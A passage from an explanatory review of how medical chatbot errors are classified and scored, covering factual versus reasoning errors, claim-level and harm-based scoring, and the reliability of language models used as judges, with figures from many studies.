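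The researchers also tried to change a model's reasoning by altering its internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, on a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified features that were most active around words typical of reasoning, then strengthened them while the model answered questions. At the better of two settings, accuracy on MedQA rose from 56.8% to 59.7%.

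Strengthening a feature tests the cause of errors more directly than reading an explanation does, because it adds no medical facts to the model. The extra correct answers suggest that the model already had some knowledge it was failing to use. But errors fell by only about 7%, and strengthening the feature may have helped the model recall facts as well as reason with them.

### Tests built around one ability

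Another approach is to sort the questions instead of the errors. Kim and colleagues used Med-HALT, a benchmark with separate tests for "reasoning hallucinations" and "memory hallucinations". In the reasoning tests, a model has to judge whether a randomly suggested answer is correct, notice when none of the options is right, or recognise that a question is nonsense. In the memory tests, it has to match papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, with their titles, links or identification numbers.

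Neither group of tests measures only the ability it is named after. A model can't reject a wrong answer about a drug unless it knows something about the drug, so it may fail a reasoning test because it lacks that knowledge. Identification numbers are arbitrary, so a model that can't remember the number of a paper on ramipril may still know that ramipril causes coughs.

Kim and colleagues also found that older medical models such as PMC-LLaMA and MedAlpaca had hallucination rates of around 60% on Med-HALT, much worse than general-purpose models. The researchers suggest that broad language and reasoning abilities matter more than medical training data. That may be right, but the general-purpose models were also newer and probably much larger, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap.

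Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, split diagnosis into stages. They gave 21 models 29 standard cases, adding information step by step, and medical students scored each stage against a reference manual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The models did fairly well on the final diagnosis. But epocrates, a reference service for doctors, reports that every model failed more than 80% of the time on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms.

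The gastrointestinal study seems to show the opposite. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lists contained a correct or useful diagnosis in 76.1% of responses, but its first choice was right in only 48.9%. Marking rules probably explain much of the difference between the studies. In the gastrointestinal study, a list succeeded if at least one of its five or six suggestions was good, whereas a list scored against a manual can fail because of what it leaves out. Rao and colleagues' models also had more information by the time they gave a final diagnosis.

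The poor lists could result from bad reasoning, and epocrates describes the models as settling on a single answer too early. But gaps in knowledge would also leave a list incomplete.

ICT&health described a test of how ten models handled irrelevant facts. The models did as well as junior medical students but not as well as senior doctors, and they tended to justify misleading details that experienced doctors would ignore. This looks like a reasoning problem, although knowing which details to ignore also takes medical knowledge.

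### How the categories shape the shares

The main results look very different side by side:

| Errors | Who assigned the cause | Knowledge or factual errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in Kim and colleagues | Physicians | At most 36% | 64% to 72%, causal or temporal |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong diagnoses | Raters | 0% | At most 6%, or up to 100% with ignored and misread clues |
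| Gastroenterologists' wrong diagnoses | The same gastroenterologists | 64% | 8%, or 34% with ignored and misread clues |
| BioMistral's wrong answers in Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 98% | 82%, with overlapping labels |

The models and cases differ, so some of the variation may be real. But changing the definition alone can move Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share from 6% to 100% with the same diagnoses, a wider range than the rest of the table covers. The columns also measure slightly different things, because "knowledge deficiency" is a claim about what a model or doctor didn't know, while "factual error" describes a statement, whatever caused it.

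The results agree more closely that models often fail to use a patient's details properly when a task supplies them, even when the models seem to have the necessary medical knowledge. The missed clues in the gastrointestinal cases, the muddled timelines and BioMistral's trouble with several discharge summaries all fit this pattern. It is of little help in estimating how often a chatbot gets a fact wrong when a patient asks about a drug.

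Some schemes make comparison harder by mixing causes with consequences. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* divides medical hallucinations into seven categories, including false medical facts, faulty reasoning chains, and harmful or unsafe recommendations. A rater could put advice based on a wrongly multiplied dose in any of these three.

The rule for what counts as an error also affects which causes appear common. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Chiranthan, 2026) compared two rules for clinical notes written from consultation transcripts. When anything not explicitly in the transcript counted as a hallucination, the average hallucination rate was 35%. When medically sound inferences, synonyms and summaries of examination findings were allowed, the rate fell to 9%. Someone sorting the errors by cause under the first rule would probably have found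 a large group of unsupported inferences, many of which would not count as errors under the second.

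## How can an answer with both kinds of error be scored?

When an answer contains both a factual error and a reasoning error, researchers can count the answer once, count it in both categories, or assign it to one category. They can also score smaller units, such as steps or claims, or score the answer's potential harm regardless of the kind of error. Their choice can determine whether a chatbot seems to struggle mainly with facts or with reasoning.

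### One set of answers, several results

Suppose raters check 100 answers from one chatbot and find nothing wrong with 80 of them. Of the other 20, 6 have only a factual error, 4 have only a reasoning error, and 10 have both. The published rates then depend on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Factual errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| One label for any error | 20% for both kinds together | |
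| Two labels that may overlap | 16% | 14% |
| One type per answer, with priority for factual errors | 16% | 4% |
| One type per answer, with priority for reasoning errors | 6% | 14% |

Morreel and colleagues used the first rule in the Antwerp study. That rule is hard to misread, but a developer can't tell from it what to fix.

When an answer can have both labels, adding the two rates counts mixed answers twice. The sum here is 30%, but it counts the ten mixed answers twice, so the true total is 16% + 14% − 10% = 20%. If a paper gives only the two rates, readers cannot work out the total. It could be as low as 16%, if every answer with a reasoning error also has a factual error, or as high as 30%, if none does.

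When each answer is assigned only one type of error, the rates add up to 20%, but the number of answers with both types is lost. Factual errors are four times as common as reasoning errors if factual errors take priority, and less than half as common if reasoning errors do.

A priority rule can also distort a comparison over time. Suppose the developer connects the chatbot to a drug reference, which removes every factual error but doesn't change its reasoning. If factual errors have priority, their rate falls from 16% to zero. The drug reference would seem to have made the chatbot's reasoning worse, because the ten mixed answers now count as reasoning errors and raise that rate from 4% to 14%.

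Publishing the three groups (6, 4 and 10) would be better, because readers can calculate every row of the table from them. But raters would then have to keep checking for errors after finding one, since a rater who stops early will record some mixed answers as having only one kind of error.

### Definitions that already contain a priority rule

Some researchers give one type of error priority without saying so. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* defines a clinical reasoning error as an invalid inference from correctly identified evidence, so a rater who classifies whole answers would label a mixed answer as factual. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* has a class for reasoning errors "despite accurate source information", which has the same effect. Under either definition, 16% of the 100 answers would be classified as factual errors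 and 4% as reasoning errors. Ten of the 14 answers with bad reasoning would be counted as factual, and a reader would know this only by noticing a few words in the definition.

In the *MedHalu* guidelines, raters were asked to select one type of hallucination for each incorrect answer: a conflict with a known fact, with the question or within the answer itself. Claude Instant's Down syndrome answer, which gave the risk as both 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, conflicts with a known fact and with itself. The definitions don't rank the types, so two careful raters could choose different types for this answer.

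*AudioProcessBench* uses an explicit rule. Each step gets exactly one of seven labels, and if several earlier errors lead to a bad step, annotators choose the most basic one according to a fixed order. This also loses information, but readers can see how because the rule is stated.

The names of the error types can also mislead, because papers use them differently. *InT* (2026), a paper on training models to correct their own reasoning, gives "2+3=6" as an example of a factual error. Morreel and colleagues would call that a reasoning error.

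### Labelling the first error

Raters can instead read an answer in order and label only the first mistake. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose of paracetamol per kilogram and then correctly multiplies it by the patient's weight, raters label the answer once, as a factual error, and don't have to classify the sentences that follow.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) gives an example in which a model simplifying a logical expression wrongly drops some brackets in step 2. Steps 5 and 7 are valid for the altered expression but don't help simplify the original one. The researchers avoided having to decide whether such steps count as correct by discarding everything after the first incorrect step.

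There is some evidence that the first error deserves special attention. In experiments on reasoning models, *FoE* (2026) found that correcting the first error prevented many later ones. Correcting a later error helped much less, because the first error was still in the text and led the model to make new mistakes.

But this rule ignores every error after the first. For *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to insert errors into step-by-step answers to 13,370 medical questions, and physicians reviewed the results. The flawed answers averaged 9.6 steps, and the first error came at step 3.2 on average. An average of 3.3 steps were wrong, so labelling only the first error would miss about 70% of the wrong steps. These proportions may differ for errors that models make unprompted. In one subset, two physicians working independently agreed on whether a step was wrong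 84.7% of the time (kappa 0.69), so labelling every step seems feasible.

The rule also depends on the order in which a chatbot presents its argument. Compare these two versions of ChatGPT's mistake about Down syndrome:

> The risk is 10%, because 1 in 100 is 10%.

> 1 in 100 is 10%, so the risk is 10%.

The two versions make the same argument, but the first error is a false risk in one and a bad conversion in the other, so the label changes from factual to reasoning. This matters for chatbots because they often state their conclusion first, as ChatGPT, Bard and Claude+ all did on that question. If the factual error came first in seven of the ten mixed answers, the rule would give 13% factual errors and 7% reasoning errors. Those rates could change if the developer told the chatbot to put its conclusion last.

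Models also correct themselves, so *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labelling later steps too. A step counts as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. *InT* instead labels only the first error from which the model never recovers. Recovery can be hard to judge, as when Claude Instant eventually gave the right figure of 1 in 100 but didn't change its choice of 3%.

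Some failures have no decisive first error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found such cases among AI agents doing long, multi-step tasks and left them out of its analysis of first mistakes. A medical answer could fail similarly if it slightly overstated a drug's benefits, played down its side effects and barely mentioned the alternative. Each statement might be defensible alone, but together they could lead the patient to a poor decision.

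### The repair test

Another approach is to ask whether the reasoning would have worked with the right facts. The rater replaces the false fact with the true one, applies the answer's method again and checks the result. Take the earlier false claim that children need 25 mg of paracetamol per kilogram. The usual maximum is 15 mg, and the child weighs 20 kg, or 44 pounds:

| The chatbot's calculation | The same method with 15 mg | Result of the test |
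|---|---|---|
| 25 × 20 = 500 mg | 15 × 20 = 300 mg, which is correct | Factual error only |
| 25 × 44 = 1,100 mg | 15 × 44 = 660 mg, more than twice the correct dose | Both kinds, because the chatbot used pounds as kilograms |

The rater has to redo the calculation with the corrected figure instead of checking whether the original conclusion still follows. A dose of 500 mg does not follow from 15 mg per kilogram, even though the chatbot multiplied correctly.

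Raters who apply the test to the ten mixed answers might find that six become right once the fact is corrected. They would then move those six to the factual group, and the rates with overlapping labels would be 16% and 8%.

Mukherjee and colleagues use a closely related method, but they leave the false premise in place and check whether the next step follows from it. The two methods usually give the same result, but they differ on Claude Instant's choice of 3%. That choice did not follow from the model's stated risk of 2%, because 1% was equally close. If a rater corrects the risk to 1%, the tie disappears and choosing the closest option gives the right answer, so the repair test finds only a factual error.

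The test also fails when the answer doesn't state the fact that needs correcting. The earlier troponin answer, which wrongly ruled out a heart attack, depends on a premise that the chatbot never wrote. If a rater adds that premise and corrects it, there is no argument left to test.

An error may also have more than one possible repair. A rater could replace 25 mg with any figure in the usual range of 10 to 15 mg, and raters who follow different guidelines might correct a fact differently. Even a clear result describes only the written argument. *FoE* corrected the text and let the model continue, which is better evidence of what the model would have done than a rater's own calculation.

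### Scoring each claim

Many researchers split the answer into claims and check each one, so they do not have to choose a single error type for the whole answer. The basic score is the fraction of claims that are supported.

Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *DAHL*, applied this to eight models and 8,573 questions generated from biomedical papers. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and another model with access to online sources judged each claim true or false. If answer i has nᵢ claims, of which sᵢ are true, the score for N answers is:

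DAHL score = (1/N) · (s₁/n₁ + s₂/n₂ + … + s_N/n_N)

GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.94, and MPT, a small open model, scored lowest, at 0.74. All eight models are now out of date. On 99 answers, the automated scores correlated at 0.55 with those of human annotators. The formula gives every answer equal weight, so one false claim out of two lowers the score as much as 10 out of 20.

The DAHL score covers only conflicts with established facts. Seo and colleagues argue that precise knowledge is more fundamental than reasoning in biomedicine, because better prompts can improve a model's reasoning to some extent. That may justify measuring factual accuracy first, but the score can't show whether an answer's reasoning is sound.

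Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024), in *K-QA*, started from doctors' answers instead. Doctors answered 201 questions from real patients, then split their answers into 1,589 statements and marked 892 of them as "Must Have". A chatbot's answer gets two scores:

Comprehensiveness = Must Have statements that the answer conveys / all Must Have statements

Hallucination = number of the doctors' statements that the answer contradicts

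GPT-4 had the highest comprehensiveness, 67.7%, when its prompt included three example answers. GPT-3.5 had the lowest hallucination score, 15.4, when it had both examples and reference documents. Manes and colleagues call this score a "hallucination rate", but it is the number of contradictions per 100 answers. GPT-3.5's 31 contradictions in 201 answers amount to about 2% of the doctors' statements.

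An empty answer would contradict nothing and get a perfect hallucination score, so that score has to be used with a comprehensiveness score. Neither score penalises a false claim about something the doctors didn't mention.

One error in K-QA probably combined a factual error with a reasoning error. A model wrote that there were no known major interactions between Buspar, an anxiety drug, and Zoloft, an antidepressant. The doctors had warned that taking them together may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. Manes and colleagues attribute the error to gaps in public medical sources and to the model's assumption that a combination must be safe if no interaction is mentioned. The score counts one contradiction but does not record the faulty inference.

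### What counts as one claim?

Claim scores also depend on how someone splits the answer. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, compared three automated methods on the same 300 answers. Doctors had written the originals on Reddit, and a language model had added explanations and expressions of sympathy:

| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Supported, according to GPT-4o | Supported by a collection of medical texts |
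|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 32% | 45% |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 70% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 82% | 65% |

The answers were identical, so the differences within each column come from how each method splits them into claims. FActScore was designed for biographies and often breaks medical advice into claims that the answer doesn't contain. For example, it turned advice about seeing a specialist if certain tests are rare into several claims, including "The tests are rare." Annotators who examined three answers found 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid, compared with 28 of MedScore's 39. VeriScore extracted too few claims, and found none in 44 of the 300 answers.

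Losing the word "if" makes reasoning errors especially hard to detect, because conditions and connecting words express much of the reasoning. MedScore is designed to keep each condition attached to its claim.

### An invalid step between two true claims

Even when an answer is split perfectly into claims, the score can miss a bad inference. The earlier example, "Paracetamol is sold without a prescription, so the daily limit is 4,000 mg," scores 100% because both claims are true. But ibuprofen is also sold without a prescription, and a reader who applied the same reasoning to it would take more than three times the usual limit of 1,200 mg a day for self-treatment.

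Claim scores miss every answer that has only a reasoning error in this strict sense, because if the bad inference had led to a false conclusion, the answer would also contain a factual error.

Suppose each of the 100 answers has ten claims. The six answers with only a factual error have one false claim each, and the ten mixed answers have two each, a false premise and a false conclusion. That makes 26 false claims out of 1,000, so 97.4% of the claims are supported, although 20% of the answers contain an error. The four answers with only a reasoning error add no false claims to the count.

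Claim scores can also penalize a single false premise too heavily. The earlier three-sentence answer about a child's paracetamol dose would score zero, even though its arithmetic is correct.

A partial solution is to treat each inference as an extra claim. "The limit is 4,000 mg because paracetamol is sold without a prescription" is false, so the paracetamol sentence would score two out of three. However, the rater would again have to judge inferences, which is difficult.

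### Longer answers have more chances to be wrong

If each claim has a probability p of being false, and errors are independent, the probability that an answer with n claims contains at least one false claim is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2% chance of error per claim, the result depends heavily on length:

| Claims in the answer | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
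| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 55% |

A chatbot that writes 20 claims per answer would have more than three times the hallucination rate of one that writes five, even if their claims were equally accurate. This makes whole-answer rates unfair to chatbots that explain more, although a patient who reads a longer answer is more likely to encounter an error.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one false premise can produce several false claims. In the extreme case where errors always came in blocks of four, 20 claims would amount to five independent blocks, and the chance of at least one error would fall from 33% to 10%.

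Scoring each claim separately removes this penalty, but padding can then raise the score. An answer with one false claim out of five scores 80%. If the chatbot adds 15 true but obvious claims, such as "Doctors can prescribe medicines", the score rises to 95% even though the error remains. Researchers can limit both problems by reporting the share of answers with an error, the share of claims that are false, and the average number of claims per answer. Cecil and Freedman found only a weak link between overall ratings and errors in individual sections, so an overall rating cannot replace these measures.

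### Scoring by harm

If an answer persuades a patient with chest pain to stay at home, a rater can see the danger without deciding whether a false fact or a bad inference caused it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark on this principle. They took 100 cases in which primary care doctors had asked specialists for advice, and listed 4,249 actions that someone might recommend, such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9:

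| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9 | The action is appropriate | Leaving it out |
| 4 to 6 | The balance of benefit and harm is uncertain | Neither choice |
| 1 to 3 | The action is inappropriate | Recommending it |

An error is more severe the farther the action's rating is from the middle of the scale. Errors on actions rated 1 or 9 are severe and have a weight of 24. Errors on actions rated 2 or 8 are moderate, with a weight of 8, and those on actions rated 3 or 7 are mild, with a weight of 1.

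Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1. An answer that includes all but the most important one covers three of the four actions, but its weighted recall is only 10/34, or 29%. Weighted precision is the share of the answer's recommendations that were appropriate, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

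In the 2026 version of the study, individual models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Recommending nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, and an answer can omit something without stating anything false or drawing a bad inference.

Harm scoring can therefore flag answers that the other methods pass. Suppose only five of the 20 flawed answers in the earlier example could seriously harm a patient, but eight of the 80 answers without errors could also do so because they leave out a vital warning. Then 13% of all the answers could cause serious harm, and eight of those 13 contain neither kind of error.

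The ratings depend on clinical opinion, mostly from specialists at academic hospitals. The three physicians' ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions, but that range can include mild, moderate and severe ratings (7, 8 and 9). Wu and colleagues therefore counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. They chose the weights of 1, 8 and 24 because these kept the ranking of models stable, so a severe error isn't necessarily 24 times as bad as a mild one. Length was less of a problem, since penalising long answers barely changed the ranking.

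*IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omissions separately from harm caused by a model's recommendations, with higher scores meaning more harm. All six models it tested had higher average scores for omissions than for recommendations. Mistral Large did better than GPT-5.2 on omissions (0.86 against 1.13) but much worse on recommendations (0.61 against 0.09). A single harm score would have hidden this difference, just as a single hallucination rate hides the difference between factual and reasoning errors.

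*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) goes further by scoring answers without assessing whether they are correct. It looks for language that could be risky to act on, such as treatment instructions and statements about urgency. This avoids expensive expert judgments, but a correct instruction to take a drug and an incorrect one might get similar scores.

Scoring by harm also loses information about errors that don't affect the recommended action. An answer that recommends the right drug for a false reason can get full marks in NOHARM, although the patient may later rely on the false reason. Some questions call for no action, so if a woman asks about the risk of Down syndrome at age 40, a list of appropriate actions offers no direct way to mark "1 in 1,000" as wrong. NOHARM's physicians rated only medical harm to the patient, while *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) includes psychological and economic harm and loss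 of autonomy.

Developers probably lose the most when an answer gets only a harm score. Suppose two chatbots recommend a drug without telling the patient to have a kidney test first. One never mentions that the drug can damage the kidneys. The other describes this risk correctly but doesn't conclude that the patient needs the test. Both get the same harm score, but access to a drug reference might help the first chatbot and do little for the second.

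## Can language models do the rating?

Language models can rate medical answers fairly well when they have evidence to check against and a narrow question to answer. They are much less reliable at finding rare errors unaided, and how closely they agree with people depends on the kind of error. Model judges are attractive because they make very thorough checking practical. An answer with 20 claims contains 190 pairs of claims that might contradict each other, and a panel of doctors is unlikely to compare every pair in hundreds of answers.

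### What a judge sees and what it returns

A judge is an ordinary language model given a prompt that describes the rating task. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) print one such prompt in full in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*. They tell the model that it is a medical expert and should "confidently and assertively identify" any sentence that conflicts with current medical literature or might otherwise harm a patient. The judge returns a list of quoted sentences, each with an explanation of the problem, a harm level from "none" to "high" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Researchers can then ignore entries below a chosen level of harm or confidence.

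This judge gets only the question and the answer, so it relies on what it learned in training. Other researchers also give the judge a reference answer, a patient's record or passages from a medical library.

To validate a judge, researchers have people label some of the same answers and compare the results. GPT-4o's verdicts matched a human gold standard on 94% of the 100 answers that Liao and colleagues checked. They then used its measured error rates to correct the results for the whole dataset, with a method called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For a hallucination rate, the correction is:

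true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If a judge flags 20% of answers, catches 80% of the hallucinated ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, the corrected hallucination rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or about 14%. If it wrongly flagged 15% of the sound answers instead, the corrected rate would be about 8%, and 100 human-checked answers are too few to reliably tell 10% from 15%. The correction also assumes that the human labels are right, but the three students who reviewed those 100 answers initially agreed poorly.

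### Experts, laypeople and older models

*MedHalu* compared language models (Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) with medical experts and laypeople as judges of hallucination. GPT-3.5 answered 2,077 health questions, with instructions to hallucinate in about three-quarters of the answers. Thirty experts and thirty laypeople then looked for hallucinations in a sample of 500. The paper appeared at a conference in May 2026, but the models it tested as judges are years out of date.

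The scores below are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones:

| Rater | HealthQA | LiveQA | MedicationQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4 with an expert's reasoning | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

GPT-4 identified hallucinations about as well as a layperson. Its accuracy was 55% to 57%. Always answering "hallucinated" would have given an accuracy of about 74%, but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

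The last row is less encouraging than it looks, because the researchers included in the prompt the experts' explanations of why they judged each answer to be hallucinated or not. An expert who writes that infections cause pneumonia, not cold air, has more or less told GPT-4 that an answer blaming cold air is hallucinated. Even with this help, GPT-4 scored below the experts on two of the three question sets. The method also saves little work, because an expert still has to assess every answer first.

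The prompt probably hurt the judges' performance. It defines one type of hallucination as a deviation "from the correct answer", but does not give the judge that answer. GPT-4 did worst on that type in HealthQA (0.61) and best on self-contradictions (0.72), which a judge can find without medical knowledge.

The paper also reports a kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels, which would require an accuracy above 90%. But it gives the experts' accuracy as 59% to 81%, so the two figures must describe different comparisons.

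### Errors written to fool a model

*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a separate benchmark with a nearly identical name. The researchers took 10,000 biomedical research questions with known answers and had a model write a false answer to each. Three other models then judged which answer in each pair was true. The researchers normally kept a false answer only if at least one of the three models chose it, and they classed it as hard if all three did.

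GPT-4o was the best judge, with an F1 of 0.74 overall and 0.63 on the hard answers. With the relevant source text, its overall F1 rose to 0.88. The source text raised the F1 of GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, from 0.61 to 0.84, which is higher than GPT-4o's score without it. GPT-4o mini's score without the source text was low partly because it was one of the three models that the false answers had to fool.

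Letting the judges answer "not sure" raised GPT-4o's F1 from 0.74 to 0.80, but the model then gave a definite verdict on only 34% of answers, so somebody would have to check the rest.

Planted errors may differ from natural ones. These false answers were kept because they fooled models, so they are probably harder for similar models to detect than typical mistakes. The mix of errors is unusual, since 76% of the false answers involve misreading the question and only 0.5% involve invented evidence. The definition of hallucination also covers incomplete answers. One example asks how penicillin treats strep throat, and the "hallucinated" answer is "Penicillin kills bacteria." That is true but incomplete, so a judge that counts only false statements as hallucinations would be marked wrong for accepting it.

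A planted error also tends to affect the whole answer, while a natural one may be a single phrase in a long and otherwise sound reply.

### Rare errors that nobody planted

Naturally occurring errors can be very hard for a language model judge to find. In *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026) collected 4,418 chatbot answers about mental health, of which 87 (2%) contained a hallucination. Clinicians, administrators, patients and carers labelled the answers. GPT-5 found only 15% of the hallucinations, and only 15% of its flags were correct.

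This is far below the recall of 71% to 80% that Cecil and Freedman measured for GPT-5, although GPT-5's flags helped decide which sections their adjudicators reviewed. Some of the false alarms on the mental health answers could be real errors that the annotators missed. The low recall is harder to dismiss, though part of it may come from the subject, because the labels reflect views about what is appropriate in therapy as well as medical facts.

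Fifty rounds of automatic prompt optimisation raised F1 in a separate test only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.45. A majority vote among three models scored 0.37.

Hussain and colleagues had a model score many narrower features, such as whether an answer names an implausible drug, and trained a conventional classifier on the scores. The classifier's precision was 77% and its recall 67%, but these figures imply that about half the answers in the test sample were hallucinated. If only 2% were, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 7%. The classifier's F1 of 0.72 is therefore not comparable with GPT-5's 0.15, which came from a sample where hallucinations were rare.

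### One judge or several?

The choice of judge can reverse a result. Liu and colleagues generated mental health questions from simulated patients, then had three small models label whether each answer recommended managing at home, seeing a doctor, or getting a test or referral. Cohen's kappa between the judges averaged only 0.118, though this measures agreement about treatment advice, not hallucinations. Much of the disagreement came from a Llama model that labeled nearly every answer as recommending both home care and a doctor's visit. The other two judges reached a kappa of 0.48 on home care.

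The two judges' ratings of the same answers still led to opposite conclusions. The chatbot recommended a visit more often when patients gave few details than when they gave many according to one judge, but less often according to the other. Both differences were statistically significant, so a researcher using only one judge would have had no reason to doubt the result. The average number of hallucinations also differed between the judges, although the study reports no kappa for those counts.

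*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a single judge, DeepSeek-R1, but gave it detailed rubrics. Each of the 4,695 medical conversations and case reports contained a deliberate trap, such as a question about "CRHI", a tumour index that does not exist. Sixty physicians checked the 20,288 rubric items. The hallucination rate, which is the share of items that a model failed, ranged from 29.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 59.0% for Qwen3.

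These rates describe how models respond to misleading input, so they don't estimate how often ordinary answers contain a hallucination. They also count omissions as hallucinations. One of the three items for the CRHI question requires the answer to discuss kidney function. An answer that rejects the fake index but doesn't discuss kidney function would get a hallucination rate of 33%, even if it said nothing false.

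The physicians checked the rubrics, but the paper reports no comparison between the judge's verdicts and theirs. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, was also one of the six models tested. It came third, behind Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the traps. This doesn't prove favouritism, but using a judge from outside the group would have removed the doubt.

### A separate call for each kind of error

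In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026) made the most careful attempt to rate different kinds of error separately. To test whether copies of a model hallucinate less when working together, they compared a single model with a panel of specialists, a debate and a layered system in which later copies revise earlier answers. They ran each set-up on four models and three tasks, with 200 items per task.

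The judge was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. It first split each written explanation into claims. It then labelled them in separate calls, each with its own question and evidence:

| Label | Task | What the judge sees | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction | Exam questions | One claim, the case, the options and a physician's explanation, then up to 20 library passages if the claim is still open | A reference refutes the claim |
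| Factual fabrication | Exam questions | The same | No reference supports or refutes the claim |
| Contextual inconsistency | Questions about hospital notes; checking discharge summaries | One claim and the source document | The document contradicts the claim |
| Logical inconsistency | The same two tasks | Two claims, then the document and the full explanation if the claims seem to conflict | The claims cannot both be true of the same patient and admission |

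When GPT-5.4-mini answered the exam questions alone, 4.2% of its claims were contradicted and 11.0% were labelled as fabricated. Collaboration clearly changed the hallucination rate in only 12 of 36 comparisons. It lowered the rate in four, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and raised it in eight with the other models.

The fabrication rate depends heavily on the library. In a pilot with 336 claims that the physician's explanation had left open, passages from the researchers' own library settled 68%, while those that came with the exam dataset settled 42%. Switching from the first library to the second would have raised the number of "fabricated" claims from about 108 to 195. Jang and colleagues therefore treat the fabrication rate as an upper bound.

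Two authors labelled samples without seeing the judge's verdicts, following instructions that strictly separated the labels. They had to mark a medically correct claim as "not stated" if the reference didn't contain it. Under the instructions for logical inconsistency, "a false statement is not a contradiction". Suppose the record describes a 60-year-old with no allergies. "The patient is 70" and "The patient is allergic to penicillin" are both false, but they are compatible, so the pair would not be labelled logically inconsistent.

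| Kind of error | Sample | Kappa between the two annotators | Average kappa between judge and annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 150 claims | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Contextual | 100 claims | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Logical | 100 pairs | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The judge agreed with the annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other, which could happen if it made fewer careless mistakes than either of them. But the annotators' level of agreement was easy to exceed, because they disagreed on 36% of the claims in the first two samples. The annotators also saw only the physician's explanation and not the library passages, so nobody checked the step that determines whether an open claim counts as fabricated.

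### Do separate calls separate the errors?

If the judge checks for logical and factual errors in separate calls, it doesn't have to choose between the two labels, which may have been a problem for the Antwerp raters. For example, Bard stated that the risk of Down syndrome is "about 1 in 100 (3%)". The logic check would flag the two figures as incompatible, and the fact check would flag the 3%. The answer would get both labels, and researchers could count how often that happens.

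Jang and colleagues could not count how many answers contained both factual and logical errors, because they never checked any answer for both. They checked exam answers only for factual errors, and answers from the other two tasks only for contextual and logical errors.

Contextual and logical labels do cover the same answers, and they overlap heavily. Of the 1,265 contradictory pairs that the judge found, only 145 joined two claims that were both faithful to the source. In the other 89%, at least one claim was presumably unfaithful, because two contradictory claims cannot both be true. A consistent record could not support both claims in any of the 145 exceptions, so either the record contradicts itself, it does not settle one of the claims, or the judge made a mistake.

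This study also defines "logical" narrowly, to cover self-contradiction but not bad inference. The earlier answer ruled out a heart attack because an early troponin test was normal. "Your troponin was normal" and "You have not had a heart attack" can both be true, so the logical call would not flag them. If the patient had had a heart attack, the false conclusion would count as a factual or contextual error. However, an explanation that considers a diagnosis and then sensibly rejects it could count as a contradiction.

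So the separate calls make each label clearer, but much of the apparent separation comes from the choice of tasks and the narrow definition of "logical". *ClinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret medical images, instead uses separate judge prompts for steps that describe the image, recall knowledge or reason. The label depends on the type of step, so a false fact that first appears in a reasoning step would presumably count as a reasoning hallucination.

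### How well recent judges agree with people

Other studies that used models from 2026 as judges report higher agreement, mainly on tasks with a clear standard. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini gave the same label as trained annotators on 95% of 3,864 rubric items (raw agreement, not kappa). In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared open answers with a reference answer and reached a kappa of 0.65 with medical experts.

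Language models agree less with physicians when the label requires more judgment. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) tested whether watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that identify AI-written text) damage medical answers. Its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with physicians more when counting invented entities (kappa 0.75) than when counting misapplied medical terms (kappa 0.42). *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Williams and colleagues in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and pooling the judges helped little. The paper therefore recommends validating a judge on each criterion separately.

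### Errors that judges share

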